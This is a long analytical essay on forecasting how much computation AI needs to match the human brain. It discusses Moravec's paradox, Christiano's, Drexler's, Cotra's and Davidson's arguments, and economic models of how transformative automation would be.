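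A large gap between the best and typical performers implies waste. Human brains are all about the same size and presumably use similar amounts of compute, so if the best mathematician gets ten times as much done as the typical one in the same time, the typical brain is wasting at least nine-tenths of its effort. In general, if the best performer is v times as productive as the typical one, the typical overhead relative to the best possible method is at least v. But this bound can be extremely loose. In the multiplication example, the fast human calculator beat the ordinary person by a factor of 100, while the ordinary person's overhead relative to a computer was 1e15. A narrow gap sets no upper limit on overhead. Nearly every adult can add 2 and 3, so performance varies very little, but the overhead is still enormous.

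Holding training time equal is also nearly impossible for the skills that matter most here. Gurevich and Blass quote an estimate from the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, which is equivalent to eight years of full-time work. Children spend nearly all of that time looking at things, and almost no one practises mathematics that much in a lifetime. Because everyone gets so much practice at seeing, practice may explain part of the uniformity that Erdil attributes to selection.

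*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied the proposal to the American labour market. Three language models scored about 19,000 work tasks on four factors: how much performance varies, how much training data exists, how much of the skill people find hard to put into words, and how far the brain's algorithms surpass those of neural networks. Management and science were rated the most exposed to automation, and construction, agriculture and maintenance the least, much as Erdil predicted. This agreement doesn't test the theory, because the models applied criteria taken from it. Schaal also acknowledges that parts of the theoretical basis have not been rigorously validated.

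### Can a machine reason without the older machinery?

A calculator avoids the waste in mental arithmetic because it can leave out the visual and motor systems and still give the right answer. It is much less clear whether reasoning in general can do without them. Moravec himself said that reasoning is effective only because sensorimotor knowledge supports it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly argues that if all of animal evolution were one training run, abstract reasoning would appear within the last 0.2% of it, and would be an easy step only because perception, action and planning were already in place.

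Suppose an engineer diagnoses a strange noise in a machine by imagining the moving parts, and that imagining them uses the same cortex as seeing them. The reasoning then takes as much compute as the imagining. A program that skips the imagining saves compute only if it can get the answer another way that takes less. In chess it can, since the rules fit on a page and a program can search through the moves. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) observes that playing chess far better than people do isn't computationally difficult. For the noisy machine, the method that takes the least compute might be a fairly complete model of how physical objects behave, and building that model could require much of what the brain's older parts do.

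The requirement is F divided by the smallest k on the list. A reasoning task that depends on efficient perception inherits perception's low overhead, so its k may be close to 1 even though the task is recent and varies widely between people. Moravec acknowledged this uncertainty in his essay *Ripples and Puddles*. He allowed that programs implementing humanlike intelligence abstractly might run on existing computers, but also that the most efficient ones might need many times the power and memory of the personal computers of the day.

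Language models provide some evidence against the strongest version of the claim that reasoning depends on perception and physical experience. They learned to reason about many subjects mostly from text, without a body and at first without images. This doesn't settle how much compute the dependence requires, because the text records what people learned by seeing and handling things, and a large network may reconstruct some of that knowledge internally.

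### Whether anyone has tested the paradox

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox on a fair sample of tasks. A proper test would plot how hard each task is for people against how hard it is for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and programmers automate them routinely. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts, and researchers mostly leave them alone. AI research concentrates on tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, and on tasks where machines greatly extend what people can do. In a sample chosen this way, the tasks that are harder for people will appear to be easier for machines, even if that isn't true of tasks in general.

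*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) comes closer to the test Narayanan describes. The researchers gave 100 small puzzles from five families to people and to three AI models. They measured difficulty for people by response time, and for models by the number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model writes while working towards an answer). Within a family, the same puzzles tended to be harder for both people and models, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all 100 puzzles, however, the correlation was negative, between -0.51 and -0.32. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for the models and easier than average for people. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on which families the researchers include, which is Narayanan's point.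 Difficulty also depends on the choice of machine. Mazes are hard for a language model, but an ordinary path-finding program solves a small one with a few operations per square.

In other samples, tasks that are harder for people also tend to be harder for models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested five AI models on long tasks that involve operating a computer. The models did badly on 76.3% of the tasks that people rated as hard, 57.4% of the medium ones and 44.4% of the easy ones. The easy tasks they did badly on tended to need close timing between seeing and acting, or checks across several kinds of media, as Moravec would have expected. In *CogToM* (2026), which tests reasoning about other people's minds, most tasks were about equally hard for experts and models. The exception was a group of tasks on which experts almost always agreed and the models' accuracy was between 30% and 80%.

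Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed domains with fully specified rules and broke down in open ones, where reasoning requires common sense. There may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire with little compute. Mathematics now looks like a partial exception to Narayanan's view that AI cannot match experts in open-ended reasoning. Wang and colleagues judge the latest systems comparable to highly skilled researchers, based on recent solutions to long-standing open problems. But mathematical proofs can be checked, and Narayanan suggests that a lack of reliable checking limits AI reasoning in fields such as law.

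His other example is computer vision, which people often cited as a hard problem for AI until it improved abruptly around 2012. This example shows that the paradox is a poor guide to what engineers will solve next, but it supports Moravec on compute. The breakthrough depended on graphics chips, and the networks that followed would have been too slow to be useful on 1980s hardware. ResNet-152 needs about 1e10 FLOP per picture, so a typical AI laboratory's computer in the 1980s, which performed about a million instructions per second, would have taken nearly three hours to label one photograph.

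The selection problem undermines the general rule that tasks hard for people are easy for machines. But a compute forecast requires only the overheads of the particular tasks on its list, and some tasks, such as arithmetic, have gigantic overheads regardless of how anyone sampled the rest. How hard a task feels is also still a bad guide to how much computation it needs, and *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) counts this mistake among the recurring fallacies of AI research. For tasks that no machine has yet performed, however, we lack support for inferring that a task will take a machine little compute because it is "recent" or difficult for people.

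### Performing a task and learning it

So far, overhead has referred to performing a task. Learning also has an overhead: the computation a brain uses to acquire a skill, divided by the least that any known training method needs to reach the same level. The two overheads can differ enormously for the same skill, and they may be linked. People are slow and unreliable at applying abstract rules, including simple ones such as whether a number is even, because a rule requires ignoring everything about the input except the part that matters. *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?* (2019) argues that this difficulty arises because the brain processes things by their similarity, which is ideal for discovering subtle patterns. Six-month-old infants can already learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. Some of the computation the brain wastes in performing tasks may therefore come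 from the same kind of processing that makes it good at learning.

The rule about old and new skills doesn't obviously hold for learning. Language is a recent skill, yet people learn it from far less text than machines do, even allowing for the models' much wider knowledge. LeCun puts the training text of a large language model at about 1e13 tokens. A person who read without pause for thirty years, at three or four words per second, would get through about 3.5e9 words, some 2,000 times fewer. Vision is ancient, but LeCun estimates that about 1e15 bytes have reached a child's visual cortex by age four. The standard training set for image classifiers has about 1.3 million photographs, or roughly 1e11 bytes. This comparison is rough, because the child learns much more than how to label photographs and does so mostly without labels. Still, it gives no sign that the brain learns its oldest skills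 from especially little data.

An easier list of tasks may reduce the compute needed to run a machine without reducing the compute needed to train it, because the machine may need more experience than a person to learn the same tasks. Suppose that F, the brain's compute, is 1e15 FLOP/s, and that the brain performs some kind of reasoning with an overhead of 1,000, so a machine can do the same reasoning at 1e12 FLOP/s. If the machine learned from as much experience as a person gets in 1e9 seconds, training would take 1e21 FLOP, a thousandth of the brain's 1e24. If it needs 2,000 times as much experience, as the comparison for text suggests, training takes 2e24 FLOP, twice as much as the brain.

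Developers only have to train a system once, though. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that every animal has to learn for itself, while a trained program can be copied, so large computers at the factory could do the learning and modest ones in each robot could use the results. Inefficient learning therefore mainly delays the first system that can do a job, while inefficiency in running the trained system makes every later copy more expensive.

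## The case for the tasks the brain does best

There are two reasons to compare brain and machine on the tasks the brain does most efficiently. These tasks may give the most accurate estimate of how much computation the brain can perform. They may also determine how much computation a machine needs to do everything a person can do. A forecaster can accept either reason without the other, because the brain's capacity and a machine's requirement are different quantities.

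### Measuring the brain's capacity

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases its functional estimates on perception and language rather than on arithmetic or board games. Natural selection never shaped the brain to multiply numbers or play Go, so a person's results at these tasks mostly show how badly the brain's wiring suits them. Recognising objects is much closer to what the brain evolved to do, and should reveal more of its capacity. Similarly, a V100 graphics chip reaches 1e14 FLOP/s on the large matrix multiplications it was designed for, but would reach only a small fraction of that on a program full of branching steps. Anyone who timed the chip on such a program would badly underestimate its capacity.

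People struggle with mental arithmetic even though neurons can multiply. Carlsmith describes a circuit that helps locusts avoid collisions, in which researchers think a single neuron computes logarithms, products and sums through the physics of its cell body and branches. Human neurons may do similar things all the time, but a person working out 47 × 86 can't feed the digits into them.

Measuring by tasks also avoids a mistake that is easy to make when counting parts. Carlsmith points out that a V100 has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and counted one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate its capacity at 2e19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times the real figure. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano proposes checking that any method of counting the brain's computation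 gives one FLOP per FLOP when applied to a digital chip. Counting transistors fails this check, but timing the chip on matrix multiplication passes it.

Drexler accepts Moravec's argument that the retina and robot vision programs are both efficient, but comparing them only requires that they be equally efficient. If both use 100 times more computation than necessary, the comparison still gives the right figure for the brain. A forecaster can therefore argue that the brain and the program work in similar ways, rather than that both are efficient. This argument fits Drexler's other comparisons better. Drexler notes that the resemblance between image networks and the human visual system fades and then disappears at higher levels of processing, so the argument from similarity is fairly good for early vision and weak for translation. Because waste in the brain lowers an estimate and waste in the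 program raises it, the highest of several estimates deserves the most trust only if its program is efficient.

Even with a good reference task, forecasters must still scale the estimate up to the whole brain. Moravec scales up from the retina by volume, which ignores differences in activity. Drexler suspects that typical brain tissue is less active than a retina in use, and suggests that a reasonable correction would lower Moravec's figure for the brain from 1e14 to below 1e13.

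Even if we knew the brain's capacity exactly, we wouldn't know how much compute a given job needs. If the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s and a program can check insurance claims at 1e11 FLOP/s, an insurer needs only 1e11 FLOP/s for that job.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, a later review of his report, Drexler writes that the performance of large language models strengthens his conclusion about brain and machine because it extends the comparison to more obviously "cognitive" tasks. This performance is good evidence that affordable machines can do such tasks. It is a weaker measurement of the brain than the comparison with vision, because the brain may be very inefficient at summarising documents or writing code.

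### Matching the brain at everything

Christiano's argument starts from what the machine has to do. Carlsmith distinguishes between the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method and the computation needed to perform them in a way that resembles the brain's own. Freedom to choose the method might seem to save a great deal, as it does in arithmetic. Christiano expected it to make no material difference to the estimate, as long as the range of tasks is broad enough. His reasoning, as Open Philanthropy recorded it, has roughly these steps:

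1. The machine must match the brain on a very broad range of tasks.
2. It must be about as useful as the brain on every input the brain could meet, including unusual ones.
3. Most algorithms do reasonably well on some family of inputs, even if they do badly on the rest.
4. The brain's method is therefore probably within an order of magnitude or two of the best possible for at least some inputs to some task.
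5. In at least one of these cases, the brain also uses a substantial part of its computing resources.
6. In that case no method can do the job with much less computation than the brain uses, so a machine that matches the brain at everything needs nearly as much computation as the brain.

One of Christiano's examples shows why it matters that the machine must handle every input. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to a logical formula's n variables makes the formula true. A brute-force program tries all 2^n combinations, about 1e9 for 30 variables and 1e15 for 50. For many formulas, a cleverer program needs only a tiny fraction of that work, so brute force has an enormous overhead. For the hardest formulas, the rough consensus among computer scientists is that no program does much better than brute force, which would put the overhead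 close to 1, although nobody has proved it. A machine that only gets ordinary formulas can be small, but one that has to match the brute-force program on every formula needs nearly as much computation as that program.

Christiano's other example is a computer from the 1960s. He expects that many of its programs, such as those for sorting, were close to optimal. Merge sort, a method from 1945, puts 1,000 records in order with at most 8,977 comparisons, and no method that works by comparing records can always finish with fewer than 8,530. Better software can therefore save almost nothing on sorting. A modern machine that has to match the old computer at every task needs about as many operations per second, even if it can do most of the other tasks with a thousandth of the operations.

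The same effect might arise in nervous systems. For example, about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters produce the rhythms that control certain muscles. Carlsmith suspects that a program could generate these rhythms directly, without simulating any neurons, which would make the circuit look very wasteful. But Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies the circuit, told him that its machinery also helps it move smoothly between modes of operation, and most computational models can't reproduce those transitions. The circuit may therefore waste a lot of computation if its task is to keep a steady rhythm, but much less if it has to keep the right rhythm in all the conditions the animal meets.

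Christiano's argument doesn't require near-optimal methods to be common in the brain, because the brain performs so many tasks on so many kinds of input. Suppose there are a million independent combinations of task and input, and the brain has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using a near-optimal method for each. The chance that it never uses one is (1 − 1e-5)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

The combinations are probably not independent, though, because they all run on the same sort of tissue. Carlsmith cites Wärnberg and Kumar (2017), who suggest that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist Carlsmith interviewed, thinks the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent one variable, probably because a single neuron is too unreliable, a problem digital chips don't have. If the brain uses 1,000 neurons where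 a program could store one number, counting spikes will greatly overstate the computation a machine needs, even on tasks where the brain's algorithm is the best there is. Christiano's claim is about the efficiency of the algorithm, so it doesn't rule out a large overhead from running that algorithm on noisy neurons.

### Does any task use most of the brain?

An efficient method raises the compute requirement only if it also takes up much of the brain. The retina may be extremely efficient, but it is only about a hundred-thousandth of the brain's size, so a machine can match it with little compute.

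People can do surprisingly well without large parts of the brain. A very small number have no cerebellum, which normally contains most of the brain's neurons. Reports suggest that some of them have mild intellectual impairments or none, although others have severe ones. Carlsmith also cites Pulsifer and colleagues (2004), who followed 71 patients after hemispherectomy, an operation that removes or disconnects one half of the cerebral cortex, done here to stop severe seizures. They report the change in IQ between surgery and follow-up for 53 patients, and for 34 of these it was less than 15 points. The diseased half may have been contributing little before the operation, so these results are weak evidence about healthy brains.

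Drexler compares the brain to neural networks that contain many specialised parts and activate only a few for each input. This design can increase a network's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation. If the brain works similarly, perhaps no single task uses most of it. But a job that combines several tasks at once could occupy most of the brain, even if each task alone occupies a small part. A surgeon, for example, has to look, listen, plan and move her hands at the same time.

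Carlsmith thinks many tasks don't need the whole brain, perhaps including language processing, scientific reasoning and understanding other people. But he expects that someone could construct tasks that need most of it, and suggests that neurosurgery and calligraphy may depend crucially on the cerebellum. He would be surprised if evolution had kept large parts of the brain that use a lot of energy but are strictly unnecessary. He also doubts that leaving parts out would reduce the compute needed by as much as a factor of ten. If he is right, any larger reduction has to come from cutting overhead, which means doing the same work with less computation.

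Meister offers a different reason to doubt that human tasks are so demanding. He estimates that people's movements convey only about 10 to 40 bits per second, and thinks we often overestimate how sophisticated our tasks are. However, a short answer can require a lot of computation. Factoring RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took the equivalent of one processor core running for 900 years.

### How much the requirement argument establishes

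Even if every step holds, the argument gives only a rough estimate. With F at 1e15 FLOP/s, a share s of one half and an overhead k of 10, the machine needs sF/k, or 5e13 FLOP/s. If s is 0.3 and k is 100, which is still within Christiano's "order of magnitude or two", it needs 3e12. A forecaster who prefers an economic list of tasks, and believes that the smallest overhead on it is 1,000, would arrive at 1e12, which is within a factor of three of the estimate at that end of Christiano's range.

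The argument also doesn't show which task sets the requirement. Christiano infers that some such task probably exists from the number of things a brain can do, so the inference gets weaker with every task a forecaster removes from the list. The demanding task could also be one that hardly matters to the economy, such as calligraphy or recognising an old school friend in a crowd after thirty years, and a list of economically important tasks would leave it out.

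### Unforeseen situations

The best reply is that a forecaster can't safely remove tasks in this way, because a job contains more than its usual tasks. A bookkeeper spends most of the day on arithmetic and data entry, which machines do with almost no computation. But she sometimes has to read a water-damaged receipt, notice that a supplier's story doesn't make sense, or calm down an angry client. Nobody can list these situations in advance, and her employer relies on her to deal with them. A machine that replaces her completely therefore needs much of the breadth that Christiano's argument requires, and an estimate based on her routine tasks will understate the computation needed. If so, Cotra might be deducting too much when she subtracts an order of magnitude for a model that does fewer things than a person.

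Drexler answers this by picturing the space of possible tasks as a floor covered by tiles, each a specialised AI system. When a new task falls into a gap between the tiles, an automated process trains a new system to fill it. No single system has to be broad, but training each new one takes time, data and computation. He estimates that a machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s could train the image and speech systems of the 2010s in hours and the translation systems in weeks, given plenty of data. That is fast compared with how a child learns, but much too slow for a surgeon who finds unexpected bleeding. Training also requires data about the new situation, which may not exist yet. Drexler expects that asking a person for advice will often be economical and effective, which would help with situations that can wait a few minutes.

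Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. In his later review, he says this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercuts his earlier argument that general systems would be hard to build. Even so, a general system may not need as much compute to run as a brain does, because a network that activates only some of its parts for each input can store many skills while using few at a time.

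Rare situations also matter less to average running costs than to the size of the largest machine. Suppose that 99% of a worker's situations need F/1,000 and the remaining 1% need F, and that each situation takes the same time. Average use is then

0.99 × F/1,000 + 0.01 × F ≈ 0.011F

A thousand such workers, each with its own machine big enough for the hardest case, would need 1,000F. If they used small machines and passed the hard cases to a shared pool of large ones, they would need about 11F on average, plus spare capacity for when many hard cases arrive together.

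Even with sharing, someone has to train at least one large model that can handle the hard cases, unless people keep handling them. In Cotra's model, training compute determines the forecast date. If people must handle 1% of all cases, and these take as long as ordinary ones, the same workforce can support at most 100 times as much work as before.

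## The case for the tasks that would transform the economy

The main argument for the economic rule is that a workforce able to support 100 times as much work would transform the economy, even if people still handled the hardest 1% of cases. Forecasters of transformative AI therefore need to estimate only the compute for the tasks that would bring about this change, not for everything a brain can do.

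To decide which tasks would transform the economy, a forecaster needs a measure of the change. Cotra told Filan that she counts AI as transformative if it makes the economy grow ten times as fast. At the time, the economy was doubling about every 25 years, or growing about 2.8% a year. She means a doubling every two and a half years, or growth of about 32% a year. At that rate, output would increase sixteenfold in ten years.

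### Three thresholds

Forecasters have proposed task lists of very different lengths, most of them close to one of three thresholds:

| Threshold | What AI must be able to do | What it can leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Most of the work of designing, programming and testing better AI systems | Everything else |
| Remote work | Any job that a person could do through a computer, such as accounting or programming | Work that needs somebody on the spot |
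| All work | Every job, including plumbing, surgery and building | Nothing |

Cotra had the remote-work threshold in mind when she built her 2020 model, especially scientific research. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, focuses only on science. He describes AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, and calls it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It could be one system or many. Some might write papers or design manufacturing processes, others might check papers for errors, and "manager" systems might assign the work.

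Karnofsky thinks that AI this narrow would be enough to transform the economy because innovation depends on the number of minds working on it, and the human population grows slowly. AI systems that have new ideas, including ideas for making more and better AI systems, would remove that limit. More systems would have more ideas, which would lead to more systems. He thinks today's computers contribute to innovation but don't start this loop because people still have to do part of the work.

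His definition doesn't specify how much faster science has to go, or whether the "human activities" include laboratory bench work. In his sketch of how such a system might learn, the system downloads papers, takes notes and writes instructions for experiments, all of which it could do without eyes or hands. If it also has to grow cells and repair microscopes, the list includes sensorimotor tasks from the start.

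Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, takes as his end point AI that can do every "cognitive task", meaning any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the human brain does. This is broader than remote work but narrower than all work. It includes some of a plumber's work, such as making sense of what the plumber sees.

Whether a job can be done remotely is a poor guide to how much compute it needs. A radiologist can read scans from home, but the job depends on good eyesight. Erdil points out that teachers and pharmacists mostly work in person, although their jobs don't require complex perception or movement. Removing physical labour from the list may reduce running compute less than expected, because some remote jobs also use the parts of the brain most likely to be efficient.

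### A crow-sized scientist

Paul Christiano expects a machine that matches the brain at everything to need nearly as much computation as the brain, but he thinks a machine that only does science might need far less. He explained why in a 2018 interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Christiano suggests looking at what evolution achieved with different amounts of computation. His rough ranking goes from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans, with about ten times as much computation at each step. If the human brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s, a crow's brain, two steps below, runs at about 1e13, and an insect's, six steps below, runs at about 1e9.

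A chess program can play far better than any human with much less computation than an insect's brain uses, so by Christiano's ladder the overhead of human chess is more than a million. People once thought chess was very hard because players feel that they are using all their intelligence. Christiano explains that people play chess with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as planning movements and reasoning about social situations. These abilities help a great deal, since a human player easily beats someone working through a simple chess algorithm with pencil and paper, but the player still loses to a computer running the same algorithm.

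Science may be similar. A scientist considers possible solutions to a problem, identifies the obstacles and looks for ways around them, again using abilities that evolved for something else. If a brain's worth of computation were reorganised for this purpose, it might consider a billion possible solutions per second. Christiano thinks that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He finds it "totally conceivable" that a mind as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would badly outcompete people at both. According to 80,000 Hours, when asked at what point AI would start to change the world drastically, he thought that a brain ten times smaller than a human's would probably be enough, and that one 100 or 1,000 times smaller plausibly would be too.

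Differences between people give some support for the first order of magnitude. In an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil estimates that chess computers improved from medium club player to world champion with about a 100,000-fold increase in compute and software efficiency combined. That puts the club player's overhead at 100,000 or more, unless the champion's brain is more efficient than the program. Erdil thinks a tenfold gap is possible in mathematical research, which would put the typical mathematician's overhead at 10 or more.

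The comparison with chess is weakest for testing ideas. A chess program can use the rules to determine whether a position is checkmate, so it can test millions of continuations without any real-world experiments. Some research has tests nearly as good. For example, a program can quickly check a formal proof or measure the speed of a new sorting routine. But a billion ideas per second are of little use to a researcher looking for a cancer drug if each idea has to go through years of trials. The researcher needs good judgement about which few ideas to try, and that may depend on much of what a human scientist knows about the physical world. The overhead of science could therefore be enormous in some fields and small in others.

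Another objection is that crows and monkeys have no science. Some of Christiano's colleagues think a special ability to build on earlier discoveries appeared only at around the human level. Christiano replies that evolution selected primates for the things primates do, not for producing a civilisation, and that people's talent for accumulating knowledge was a by-product. He thinks monkeys fail to accumulate knowledge largely because of how they imitate one another and how often they forget, rather than because they are too stupid. If evolution had selected for civilisation, he thinks, a cruder one would have appeared in a less intelligent animal. His reply makes it plausible that science can be done with less than a human brain, but it doesn't show that a crow's brain is enough.

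### Why automating AI research might be enough

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, lowered her bar for transformative AI from doing nearly all remote work to doing most of the tasks in AI research and engineering. She had previously reasoned that AI would automate science, which would greatly increase the number of scientists and so speed up technological progress. She now added an earlier step, in which AI automates AI development and the resulting systems automate the rest of science. For example, if people alone would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

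This change affects both main quantities in her formula for training compute. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, which lowers F, the running compute. The change may also lower H, the horizon length. In 2020 Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills as efficiently as a person does. To train that ability, developers might have to let the model learn a skill, such as a hard video game, from scratch and count the entire process as one data point. That possibility raised her median horizon to several hours. By 2022 she thought the first transformative models would not need this ability if they could speed up AI research.

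AI research also suits training on short horizons. Developers can train models on published code, their companies' private code and even recordings of their engineers' keystrokes. Cotra argues that most of the reasoning behind a piece of code is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimenting that produced it.

If the horizon falls from three hours, or 10,800 seconds, to 32 seconds, the average for Cotra's original short-horizon anchor, training compute falls by a factor of about 340. If the model can also be a tenth of the size, training compute falls by a further factor of 10^1.8, or about 63, because the number of data points in the 2020 report grew with the 0.8th power of the number of parameters. Together, the two changes reduce training compute by a factor of roughly 20,000. The shorter horizon accounts for the larger reduction, and a forecaster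 could accept it while believing that the brain is efficient at everything.

Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She listed several reasons roughly in order of importance, the first being a lower bar for what counts as transformative.

Erdil also expects research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. His 2024 list, based on his evolutionary criteria and on the supply of training data, includes:

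- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research;
- software engineering;
- art that doesn't depend on movement or on having a human artist, such as novels, music and digital images;
- large parts of senior management.

He thinks managers may keep their jobs for social and legal reasons while AI makes them much more productive. He expects the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate, because it requires dexterity.

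Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, takes a need for scientific skills as a sign that AI in general will manage a task early, since evolution gave people highly efficient methods for seeing and moving but not for scientific reasoning. Erdil disagrees with Eloundou and colleagues, whose 2023 study of how language models might affect different jobs took a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would resist automation by language models.

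### From a fifth of the work to all of it

Davidson, who, like Cotra, worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much the length of the list matters by comparing the training needed for AI that can do all cognitive tasks with the training needed for AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task only if using it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. He chose 20% because a single success, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for 5%, while AI that could do 50% might already have roughly transformative effects. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so 20% of the work was worth about $10 trillion a year.

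His best guess is that the full list takes 10,000 times as much effective compute for training as the first 20%. With 2020 algorithms, he puts the full list at 1e36 FLOP and the first 20% at 1e32. He considers any ratio from 10 to 100 million plausible, because his evidence points in different directions:

- **Language models.** GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that going from 20% to 100% would take two more improvements of that size, which comes to 300 × 300, or about 1e5.
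- **Brain size.** People with brains 10% bigger have IQs about 5 points higher. A tenfold increase is about 24 increases of 10% in a row, so it would add about 120 points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to cover the difference. A model ten times as big might need 100 times as much training compute. He calls this extrapolation heroic.
- **Horizon length.** If the easier tasks need a horizon of ten seconds and the hardest need a month, the ratio is more than 1e5 from this alone.
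- **Practical difficulties.** It can be so awkward to automate part of a job that AI good enough to be worth the trouble is nearly good enough to do the whole job. This suggests a smaller ratio.

The brain-size comparison is the most relevant to the choice of reference task, but Davidson points out that it treats AI as a less intelligent person, who is worse than other people at everything. Real AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so even a quite limited system might automate a lot of work. An extreme case would be an AI with a crow-sized brain that could do science.

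If data needs grow in proportion to the size of the model, a ratio of 10,000 represents a factor of 100 in running compute, which happens to be the ratio between a crow and a human on Christiano's ladder. But if the horizon accounts for the whole ratio, both systems need the same running compute, and brain-equivalent compute would be the same for either list.

### The work that remains

The strongest objection to a short list is that the tasks left off it may hold back everything else. A builder who gets architectural drawings for free still needs somebody to lay the bricks. Erdil said on Epoch AI's podcast that mathematics is one input to technological progress among perhaps hundreds of possible bottlenecks, so automating it wouldn't suddenly produce a large number of inventions. Matthew Barnett, his colleague at the time, expects AI to have most of its effect by doing ordinary work throughout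 the economy, such as resource extraction, manufacturing and maintenance, rather than by acting as a "country of geniuses". Both think people overlook how important this work is because nearly everybody can do it.

Davidson uses a standard economic model to estimate how much the remaining tasks matter. Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks, and y is the amount of each task that gets done. Total output is then

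Y = (average of y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ describes how well one task can substitute for another. When ρ is negative, the tasks complement one another, and a shortage of any of them holds back total output. At first, workers do one unit of every task, so Y is 1. AI then takes over a share x of the tasks, and the workers move to the rest. They now do 1/(1 − x) units of each remaining task. If AI does an unlimited amount of its own tasks, those tasks add nothing to the average, because a huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero. That leaves

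Y = [(1 − x) × (1/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. If AI instead does only as much of each task as the workers do of theirs, output rises to 1/(1 − x). The first two columns of results below therefore show the range for several values of x:

| Share of tasks that AI does | Output if AI only keeps pace with workers | Output with unlimited AI, ρ = −0.5 |
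|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Cotra's definition of transformation implies a sixteenfold increase in economic output over ten years. Leaving ordinary growth aside, AI would have to do about 60% of tasks to produce that increase under the more favourable assumption, and about 94% under the less favourable one. Both figures are below 100%, so the every-task rule is too strict, but they are too high for AI to reach by taking over only a handful of intellectual professions.

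In Davidson's figures, training AI that can do 20% of tasks takes 1e32 FLOP, and training AI that can do all of them takes 1e36. If each tenfold increase in between adds the same share of tasks, AI that does 60% of tasks takes 1e34 FLOP, a hundredth of the requirement for all of them, and AI that does 94% takes about 5e35, or half. The economic rule therefore lowers the compute requirement by a factor of 100 if tasks substitute for one another fairly well, but only by a factor of about 2 if they don't.

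Estimates of AI's economic effect can be much lower than those in the table if they assume that AI affects fewer tasks and saves less on each one. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. As Erdil explains the calculation, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages, and automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those. That leaves 4.6% of all tasks, which would become about 15% cheaper. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for improved versions of the language models of the time, but that AI ten years later could do many tasks that those models couldn't do at all.

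### Whether physical work sets the requirement

Christiano guessed that the manufacturing, logistics and construction work that capable robots could do makes up between 10% and 25% of the American economy. If AI does everything else but only keeps pace with workers, output rises four- to tenfold, which falls short of sixteenfold. With unlimited AI and ρ at −0.5, output rises 64- to 1,000-fold. If physical work makes up 25% of the economy, a sixteenfold increase requires ρ to be −1 or closer to zero. Nobody knows ρ well enough to rule out a lower value, and Davidson describes the evidence for his choice as only weakly relevant.

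The model also assumes that workers move easily to the tasks that remain, but an accountant can't quickly become a plumber. If nobody changes jobs, unlimited AI doing 75% of tasks multiplies output by 16 rather than 64.

Machines and buildings limit growth too. In Davidson's full model, they do a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. He makes what he calls a wild guess that, without more equipment, even unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise output only about sixfold. Getting from sixfold to sixteenfold would require building factories, power stations and robots, which is mostly physical work. Barnett told the podcast that he was only 70% to 80% sure that even a cheap system as good as people at everything would lead to growth above 30% a year.

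So sensorimotor tasks probably belong on the list, at least in part. Including them doesn't necessarily raise the requirement back to F, because the brain may spend only a small share of its computation on moving boxes. Christiano thinks that lower animals' control of their movements shows how much better robots could be, and that robots could work flexibly in warehouses and on building sites even before AI reached the level of a crow. If he is right, 1e13 FLOP/s or less would be enough for much physical work, even if animal brains waste no computation on seeing and moving.

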